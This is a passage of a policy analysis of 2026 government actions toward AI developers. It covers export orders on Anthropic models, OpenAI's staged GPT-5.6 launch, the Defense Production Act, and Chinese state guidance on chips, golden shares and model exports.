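The two sides disagree about what attackers could do with other available models, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that switching a model off costs the country $500 million, and that a serious attack using it would cost $20 billion. Switching it off is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points. But if nine out of ten attackers who lost the model would carry out the same attack with another one, the risk of an attack using the model would have to be above 25% to justify switching it off. Anthropic's tests of weaker models therefore matter more than its general assurances.

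The evidence about Chinese models is mixed. In late June Axios reported two evaluations showing that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, which would mean that holding back an American model removed little danger. A month later the British and American test institutes found K3's hacking skills well behind those of the leading models. That would make a short delay to check a leading American model's safeguards easier to defend, because the model would add more danger. The order against Fable 5 still looks like a mistake on the evidence Anthropic has published, because it was much broader than the problem. GPT-5.6's staged launch was less disruptive, since trusted partners could use the model while others waited.

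### Making a company do more

A response to a rival usually requires a company to build something. Most of the powers used in 2026 stop things.

| Step by the government | What it stopped | What the company did in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude | Nothing; it kept both restrictions |
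| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models, for everyone at first | New classifier, promises of early access and computing power for government tests |
| Request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 | A general launch, for about two weeks | Nothing publicly known |

The export order achieved more than the others because the government had something to offer in return. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards, report malicious activity and assign more staff to work with government testers. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI in May. These commitments contribute to safety and to the government's knowledge, but none of them makes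 the next model better.

The Defense Production Act is the one power designed to get a company to produce more. In March 2020 Trump invoked it to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. GM had already announced that it would build them with Ventec, a specialist manufacturer, so the order probably added less than it appeared to. That April the government signed a contract to pay $489 million for 30,000 machines. The money and a willing manufacturer may well have mattered more than the legal compulsion.

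Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions would have been harder. The company could have argued that its usage policy was part of its usual terms of sale, which a buyer with a priority order normally has to accept. The government could have replied that it wanted a product Anthropic already supplied, on the same servers, with two sentences removed from the contract. No court has settled the question. If Claude itself refused some military requests, removing those refusals might require retraining it, and it is doubtful that a law about filling orders can compel a company to make a different product.

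Priority orders would work better on hardware. The Pentagon could use them to get chips or transformers for its own data centres before cloud companies got theirs. But the orders wouldn't increase chip production in the short run, so the Pentagon would be taking chips from another customer, perhaps a developer about to train a response to the latest Chinese model.

### How Beijing steers its companies

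Chinese officials also restrict companies, often through unpublished guidance. Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China in July 2025. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using it, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told firms including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. In November, Reuters reported guidance requiring new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong a year later suggest that officials were still prepared to hold back chips that Chinese companies wanted.

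Guidance like this can also push companies towards Chinese suppliers, since a developer that can't easily buy Nvidia chips becomes a customer for Huawei. Switching can slow a company's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Persistent technical problems led the company to return to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and companies in China rarely confirm what officials have told them.

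A state shareholding can give officials a seat on a company's board. In 2021 a firm linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its directors. A small stake with special rights like this is called a "golden share". The US government's stake of nearly 10% in Intel came with no board seat. Chinese officials have mostly used golden shares to supervise online content, so it isn't clear how much the shares affect what a company's AI researchers build.

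Ordinary state investment involves the AI developers more directly. Zhipu raised money from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within about a month in early 2025. City governments like these compete for promising companies, and their interests may differ from Beijing's, so Norris's point about divided officials applies to China too.

Officials in Beijing have also reportedly debated limiting overseas access to Chinese models. They could build on existing export controls. In August 2020 China added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Limits on models would keep foreign competitors from studying Chinese methods, but developers such as Moonshot would lose the foreign users they gained by releasing open weights. Since nobody can recall published weights, any limit would affect only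 later models.
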